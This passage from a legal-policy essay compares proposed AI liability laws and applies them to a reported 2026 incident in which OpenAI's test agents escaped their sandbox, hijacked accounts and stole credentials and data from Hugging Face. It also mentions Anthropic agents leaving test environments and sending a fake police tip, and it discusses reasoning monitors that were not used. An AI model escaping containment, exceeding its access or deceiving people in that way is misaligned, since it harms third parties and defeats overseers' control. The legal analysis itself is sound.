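Aguirre's rule would make the firms that create, provide or host a system jointly and severally liable, but not its end users. The ARCH Act imposes joint and several liability on a narrower group, the "chain of development", which includes the developer of the base model, firms that substantially fine-tuned it, and firms that released its weights. Each firm in the chain must itself be a frontier developer, so it must have passed the compute threshold.

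Suppose the flood caused $2 billion in damage. The firm that adapted the model for pumps is a start-up, so it isn't in the chain. The bill also expressly exempts deployers, distributors, cloud companies, end users and universities, provided the developer does not control them. The base developer would be the only firm liable under the bill and would owe the full $2 billion. Victims could still sue the water company for negligence, because the exemption applies only to claims under the bill.

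However, the developer might not be able to recover anything from the water company. The bill gives the developer a claim for contribution only against other responsible developers. To recover from the water company, the developer would need to rely on the state's general law of contribution, and the company would argue that the exemption protects it. The legislature should settle this point, because it affects how careful a deployer will be with a powerful agent.

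Joint and several liability would matter more if two frontier developers were involved. Suppose one published a model's weights, and another retrained the model and released the version that caused the $2 billion loss. The court would divide responsibility according to how much each firm contributed to the model's dangerous abilities and to how it was deployed, and how close the firm's actions were to the harm. If the court assigned 60 percent to the first developer and 40 percent to the second, but the second could pay only $200 million, the first would have to pay the remaining $1.8 billion.

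The institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would allow joint and several liability across the whole AI supply chain. That makes more sense in a product liability bill, which requires a defect, than in the ARCH Act. It would be harsh to make a small company pay for a $2 billion catastrophe if it had used a sound product carefully.

The ARCH Act also tries to stop developers from using subsidiaries to avoid liability. A parent company counts as a frontier developer if it has "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. This is close to the US Supreme Court's test in *Bestfoods*, which let parent companies avoid liability for subsidiaries they controlled but did not run. A parent that set a subsidiary's budget and bonuses but left daily decisions to its staff might escape the Act in the same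 way.

The bill doesn't require insurance or minimum assets, so it does nothing about developers that can't pay damages. The exemption for cloud companies would also remove a possible source of compensation.

### Open-weight releases

The ARCH Act would make it easier to sue a developer that publishes a model's weights. Under the common law, the developer could argue that it only supplied the model and no longer controlled it. The bill would make the developer strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or from any model derived from it.

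If someone trained away a model's safeguards and used it to make a weapon, the foreseeability requirement probably wouldn't protect the developer, since developers know that people do this. It might protect the developer if several other firms had later added abilities that the original model lacked.

The five-year limit lets developers stop planning for liability from old models, and a model that is exceptional today may be ordinary by then. But another clause, which has no time limit, includes firms that release weights in the chain of development. If a catastrophe happened in the sixth year, a plaintiff could rely on that clause. A court might well hold that the specific five-year rule prevails, but the bill should make that explicit.

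### Defenses and contracts

A developer sued under the ARCH Act could not defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care, or that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill has no equivalent of Aguirre's safety cases. Once the plaintiff proves that the model caused a catastrophe, the main remaining argument is about proximate cause, for example whether a criminal's misuse was too remote from what the developer did. The institute gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the harm it wants to cover, so it evidently does not want every crime to excuse the developer, but the bill never says so directly.

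State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. Such penalties are hard to justify against a developer that took every reasonable precaution, because penalties are usually meant to punish wrongdoing.

The bill would override contract terms that send victims to arbitration or limit what they can recover. It would also void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. Read literally, this clause would void a developer's liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer and a liability policy is a promise to indemnify. The institute presumably doesn't intend this, since insurance would help victims get paid. A legislature could fix this by exempting insurance policies.

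### Bills in Congress

The closest federal proposal to strict liability is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The flooded householders are third parties, and the draft's focus on agents fits their case better than the ARCH Act's focus on catastrophes.

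In their AI Agent Accountability Act, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, propose a fault-based rule for hacking by AI agents. Hawley said the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

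Those descriptions imply different standards. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, while failing to set reasonable limits sounds like negligence. If a developer's staff never thought to test whether a model could break into hospital networks, but careful firms would have tested for this, the developer was negligent but probably not reckless.

Even a recklessness standard could help some victims. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own, and negligence law often doesn't compensate a company whose only loss was the cost of an investigation. But a careful developer would owe nothing under either version. Hawley announced the bill on September 29, 2026. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it.

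Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released on March 18, 2026, takes a product liability approach, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A victim would not have to propose a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the AI LEAD Act also uses. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* notes that a deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would count as a developer. A developer and a deployer that both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable. The start-up in the flood example, which adapted the model for pumps, could therefore owe the whole loss under this draft, but the ARCH Act would exempt it.

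Illinois has considered a bill that would protect developers instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and that critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 people and $1 billion in property damage.

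The Illinois bill's thresholds are close to those in the ARCH Act, but the bill has the opposite effect. If a merely negligent developer caused a flood that did $2 billion in damage, it would owe the full amount under the ARCH Act and nothing under the Illinois bill. If the flood did $500 million in damage, neither bill would change the developer's liability for negligence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains the case for offering immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. Companies may be more open about their practices if plaintiffs can't use what they disclose. This is a serious argument, since liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and recording them. But the Illinois bill requires little in return for immunity. A developer could publish a weak protocol, follow it carelessly and still be immune, as long as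 it wasn't reckless.

| Proposal | Would a careful developer pay? | Harm covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Any harm by an autonomous, general and highly capable system | Essay, 2025 |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Yes | Harm to non-users from conduct that would be a tort or crime by a person | Introduced in 2025, did not pass that year |
| ARCH Act | Yes | Catastrophic harm | Model bill, July 2026 |
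| CLAIM Act | Yes | Harm by AI agents | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | Hacking by AI agents | Announced September 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Yes, in some product claims | Harm from AI products | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No, and many negligent ones would not either | Critical harms | Introduced February 2026 |

### The White House view

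The Trump administration argues that existing liability law will control AI companies better than new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his statement describes strict liability better than current law, under which a careful developer often owes nothing.

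The administration's framework for federal legislation is narrower than Bessent's statement. According to The Fulcrum's summary, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could lead to too many lawsuits. Under this framework, if a criminal used a hosted model to open the water company's valves, the developer would have a defense even if it had been careless about safeguards. Under current negligence law, the householders could at least argue that the developer should have guarded against that crime.

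The White House also relies on pressure outside the courts. On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". On October 9, a new White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Neither the commitments nor the warning gives a victim a basis for collecting damages.

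Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, partly supported the administration's view at Hawley's Senate hearing on September 30. He said that judges could adapt state tort law to AI and the Federal Trade Commission could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices. But he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. These positions are consistent because judges can adapt negligence law to AI agents and still not hold careful developers liable.

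### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. A preemption clause could block a state's ARCH Act before anyone used it.

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the sponsors want uniform national rules. They invited changes before introducing the bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

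The ARCH Act declares the "development, training, and release" of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so it would be an obvious target for that clause. An ordinary negligence suit should be safer, since the duty of care applies to everyone. The case would be harder if a state court extended the existing doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to AI. The developer would argue that the ruling targets AI development, and the plaintiff would answer that the same doctrine covers blasting and gasoline.

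If Congress passed both of Trahan's drafts, federal strict liability could replace the state version. If it passed only the Great American AI Act, victims would have to wait three years for new state legislation, and would have no new federal claim in the meantime.

Blackburn's draft also aims for a single set of federal rules, but Barnes & Thornburg point out that it preserves generally applicable state laws and may leave states considerable room to regulate. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulations while reinforcing the common law. That approach would suit supporters of a strict liability statute less well than supporters of negligence, who want courts to develop the rules case by case.

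### Europe's strict liability proposals

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. An operator would be liable even if it proved that it had been diligent or that the system had acted autonomously, unless the harm was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond its control. These operators would have to carry insurance. For less risky systems, liability would still depend on fault, but the operator would have to prove that it wasn't at fault.

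The proposal distinguished frontend operators from backend operators. A frontend operator has some control over the system's use and benefits from it, while a backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. In the flood example, the water company would be the frontend operator and the developer of a hosted model might be a backend operator. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly and severally liable and could then seek contribution from one another according to how much control each had. But a backend operator that was also the system's producer would generally fall under product liability law instead, so the developer might be liable only for a defect.

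The proposal also capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Each cap covered the total paid to everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If a system caused a flood that did €10 million in property damage, the householders would receive only 10 percent of their losses. The caps would have made insurance easier to obtain but left victims with most of the cost of a large accident.

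The Commission instead proposed the new product liability directive and the fault-based AI Liability Directive, the second of which it later withdrew. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study that the Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned, Andrea Bertolini argued for returning to strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. He wanted legal certainty and the same rules across the EU.

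Making a single operator liable would simplify claims and insurance, as channeling liability to the operator does for nuclear plants, but joint and several liability protects victims better if that operator can't pay. An insurance requirement is therefore more important when the law makes one operator liable than when it lets victims sue every responsible firm.

### Innovation, small firms and open models

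Opponents worry that strict liability would slow American companies competing with China. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and avoid falling behind, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar argument.

The more dangerous a developer's models are, the more the rule would slow it down. If a developer with 10,000 business customers has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion catastrophe, its expected cost is $2 million a year, or $200 per customer. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected cost is $100 million a year, or $10,000 per customer. A developer therefore can't easily claim both that a catastrophe is very unlikely and that paying for one would make its business unprofitable.

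The developer's argument about uncertainty is stronger. An insurer that can't estimate the risk may charge several times the expected loss or refuse cover. The developer may also have to defend lawsuits over harm its models didn't cause. Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits that developers can't charge for also applies here.

Small firms would have little direct exposure under the ARCH Act because of the compute threshold and the exemptions. They might still pay higher prices or lose access to a model if its developer thought their business too risky. The threshold has to cover dangerous models and spare small firms, and it does both less well as training gets cheaper. A threshold based on spending or revenue would protect start-ups better, but people harmed by those start-ups would have to rely on existing law.

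The objection is stronger for open-weight models. A developer can't charge the unknown users of a published model for the risk, so some developers would probably stop publishing their most capable models, which would hurt independent researchers. Supporters can answer that the bill covers only catastrophic harm, and that a developer shouldn't publish a model if it is unwilling to pay for a foreseeable catastrophe. This answer is persuasive for a model that can design a pathogen, but less so for one whose main danger is that another firm might later improve it.

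The ARCH Act has a gap for foreign open-weight models. It covers a Chinese developer whose model harms a resident of the state, but victims may be unable to collect a judgment in China, and the bill exempts the American company that hosts the model. An American developer that published a similar model would have to pay, so the rule could push customers toward foreign models whose victims have less protection. The AI LEAD Act in the US Senate would require foreign AI providers to register. A state could instead remove the exemption for hosts and distributors when the developer is beyond the reach of American courts. Victims would then have someone to sue, and the host would have a reason to check the model before offering it.

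## The rules applied to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published more evidence against itself than most plaintiffs could get. But the intrusion injured nobody and apparently did no physical damage, which limits how much most of the rules could help Hugging Face.

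### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The main one was a research model it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet but found a way onto it, and on July 10 they began using other people's Hugging Face accounts. They then took a limited amount of private data and a number of credentials (passwords and similar keys). They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. No person told them to do any of this.

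Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, and was still checking whether the intruders had reached its partners' or customers' data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

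OpenAI says it discovered the break-ins on July 19, when a security alert led it to investigate. The next day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and it told the public on July 21, eleven days after the agents first used accounts they had no right to use. But one OpenAI team had seen an agent on the internet without permission in late May, nearly eight weeks earlier. In early July the agents overloaded an internal system, and OpenAI's security staff repaired it and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that problem did not realize the significance of what the other team had seen.

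Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face published its disclosure. OpenAI says it discovered the attack through its own monitoring. On either account, the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it.

Graham's outlet, Nextgov, reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that an agent had also got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also left test environments and hacked other systems. Stanciuc reports that in another test,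 Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police.

### Negligence

Hugging Face could prove carelessness more easily than the flooded householders could, because it could name a precaution that OpenAI already had. OpenAI uses software that reads an agent's written reasoning and warns staff about misconduct. It ran this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the version it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

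Suppose monitoring the tests would have cost $1 million and cut the chance of a $20 million intrusion from 10 percent to 2 percent. Monitoring would have reduced the expected harm by $1.6 million, more than it cost, so leaving it out would have been careless under the Hand formula. OpenAI could hardly call the harm unforeseeable, since it was testing the models' ability to hack.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in the public ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It had a fair reason to test without them, because the tests were supposed to show what the models could do, and safeguards that restrain a model would have distorted the results. But that doesn't excuse the lack of monitoring, since staff can watch a model without restraining it.

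OpenAI has a better defense on causation. It used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors, so the July version might have missed the signs. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had not stopped the tests after the sightings in May. That second argument would be awkward to make to a jury, however, because OpenAI would be admitting that it might have ignored an alert.

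Even if it proved breach and causation, Hugging Face would probably recover little in negligence. Suppose it spent $3 million on investigating the intrusion, changing credentials and reassuring customers, and $200,000 on restoring files the agents destroyed. A court that treats electronic files as property might award the $200,000 but refuse most or all of the $3 million as purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to guard against agents that commit what would be crimes could allow Hugging Face to recover the $3 million. Strict liability alone would not, because it removes the need to prove carelessness, while Hugging Face's main obstacle is the limit on recovering purely economic loss.

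### The intent problem in computer-crime law

A person who did what the agents did would be committing a serious crime. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and OpenAI's staff intended only to run a test. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

According to the nonprofit that later sued OpenAI, METR found that some of the agents had recognized that their conduct was out of scope and unethical. That awareness is hard to attribute to their developer. Courts often treat an employer as knowing what its employee knows at work, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Weil is probably right about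 a break-in that costs its victim only money. If the agents had injured someone, ordinary negligence law would apply.

Paul Ohm made a similar point at the Senate hearing that Hawley chaired on September 30, 2026. According to Roll Call, he said hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm called the Hugging Face attack a concrete example of gaps in the law. He suggested amending the federal act so that people could sue developers and deployers for damages when an agent commits a cyberattack. The act already lets some victims sue hackers, but it bars suits over negligently designed software, and Hugging Face would have to allege something close to that.

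Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's hacking law, which requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly". LASST's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on a California statute, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

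That statute takes a defense away from OpenAI, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The sightings in May partly support this, but knowing that an agent has reached the internet is different from knowing that hundreds of agents are inside another company's servers, which OpenAI seems not to have known until July 20.

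### Product liability and dangerous activities

A product liability claim would fail at the outset, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model that led the attack. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. Even if customers could already pay to use that model, the harm came from OpenAI's test of it, which used fewer safeguards than customers get. The new European directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it compensates only individuals.

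The dangerous-activity rule suits OpenAI's conduct better. OpenAI alone was in charge of the agents, and few organizations test anything like them. It is harder to say whether the risk remains high despite reasonable care. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If it ran 1,000 tests, 80 losses of control would be a rate of 8 percent, not far below the rate at which field fires escaped in *Koos*. The same number in 10 million tests would suggest a much smaller risk. Better precautions might also have prevented many of these incidents.

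A court could find that such tests threaten physical harm, since hacking agents can reach industrial equipment. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the Senate hearing about an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report). But for its claim to succeed, Hugging Face would also have to show that it had suffered physical harm itself, and copied data and stolen credentials probably don't count.

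### Who else could be responsible

Joint and several liability would add little here, because OpenAI trained the models, designed the tests and ran them. Companies whose software flaws the agents exploited might be liable if they had been careless, but a flaw that nobody knew about is weak evidence of carelessness. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's own security was poor. If a court assigned Hugging Face 10 percent of the responsibility, Hugging Face would recover 10 percent less in damages.

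LASST and California have each sued both OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. If courts apply the approach in *Bestfoods*, control alone won't make the foundation liable. The plaintiffs would need evidence that it took part in decisions about how OpenAI tested its models.

### Would the proposed laws reach the case?

The ARCH Act would not apply to the break-ins, because nobody died, the losses were apparently far below $1 billion, and the theft of a few datasets is not a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends the bill partly by arguing that developers keep the evidence of negligence inside their labs. OpenAI's candor about the Hugging Face attack seems to contradict this, but the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide details of the full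 set of incidents. Victims of the other attacks may still be unable to prove negligence.

The CLAIM Act is more promising because it covers harm caused by AI agents and would hold OpenAI responsible even if the company had been careful. Hugging Face would still need the final version to cover purely economic loss.

The AI Agent Accountability Act fits the case best, although it would not impose strict liability. As 葉 describes the bill, it would amend the federal hacking law to make a developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowing or reckless use. The standard for developers is therefore close to negligence.

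OpenAI was both developer and operator. It was testing its models' hacking ability, so it plainly should have known about that ability. The missing monitors are good evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The existing federal law counts the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in as a loss. If the bill keeps that definition, Hugging Face could recover what it spent on the investigation. The bill's criminal penalties could not apply to the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

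### Lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons." A company that works closely with AI developers may well be reluctant to sue a large one. If so, liability rules will deter little in cases like this unless someone else can bring the claim.

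LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages. It says it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit," according to Bot Mutiny.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

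The state wants an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack counts as one violation, the penalty is $1.75 million. If the court counts each misled customer instead, a million customers would bring it to $2.5 billion. Neither the injunction nor the penalties would compensate Hugging Face for its costs.

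On September 28 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, in a suit the state filed in June. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, Bot Mutiny reports.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would leave the same gap as American product liability.

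### If the agents had shut down a hospital

At the hearing, Hawley gave the example of AI agents that "crash a hospital ER." Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws. A second firm fine-tunes it to test network security, and a third runs the resulting agents for its clients. The agents leave the network they should be testing, break into a hospital's network and shut down its systems for a day, and some patients die.

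Death is physical harm, so the families would not face the economic-loss limits that restrict Hugging Face's claim. But even under strict liability, they would have to prove that the shutdown caused the deaths, and many hospital patients are already gravely ill. Suppose 20 patients die that day, when 8 would normally have died. The shutdown probably caused 12 of the 20 deaths, or 60 percent, so each family can argue that it more likely than not caused their relative's death. If 14 die instead, the shutdown probably caused 6 of the deaths, or 43 percent, and no family could win on the statistics alone. Medical records would settle some of these cases.

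The families' claims would vary from firm to firm:

| | Negligence | Product liability | Dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that published the weights | Hard to prove, because the model changed after release | Possible if the release was commercial and the original model defective | Weak, because it only supplied the model |
| Firm that fine-tuned the model | Good if it removed safeguards or skipped tests | The best product claim, because it sold a finished system | Weak, because it did not run the agents |
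| Firm that ran the agents | Good if nobody was watching them | Weak unless it changed or resold the system | The best of the three, because it carried on the activity |

The families' best claims may be against the firms with the least money. Suppose the damages are $100 million, and a court would assign 30 percent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 percent to the fine-tuner and 40 percent to the deployer. The fine-tuner is insolvent, and the deployer can pay only $10 million. If the developer isn't liable, the families collect $10 million. If it is severally liable, they collect $40 million. Under joint and several liability, they collect the full $100 million, and the developer pays $90 million of it. To collect in full, the families therefore need both a ground for holding the developer liable and a rule that makes it pay the others' unpaid shares.

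Some proposals would supply one or both. The Tsalidis bill would classify frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability across the supply chain, but the families would still have to prove a defect. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system would count as its developer, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Act would also void contract terms between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit liability, which could stop the developer from shifting the loss back to the smaller firms.

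LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended making developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injury or death tied to an AI-related cyber incident. This rule would cover the hospital deaths but not the losses at Hugging Face. A single death would be enough to trigger it, whereas the ARCH Act's threshold is 100.

The families could still argue that the ARCH Act applies because shutting down a hospital significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. If a court agreed, the developer would be strictly liable if the catastrophe was foreseeable and happened within five years of the developer publishing the weights. The other two firms would owe nothing under the Act unless they were also frontier developers. If the court decided that shutting down one hospital was not a significant enough disruption, the families would have no claim under the Act.

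Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer that publishes an open-weight model with hacking abilities probably knows about them, so its liability would depend on whether it had used reasonable safeguards. Because users can remove the safeguards built into such a model, a court would have to decide whether those safeguards were still reasonable or whether the developer should not have released the weights.
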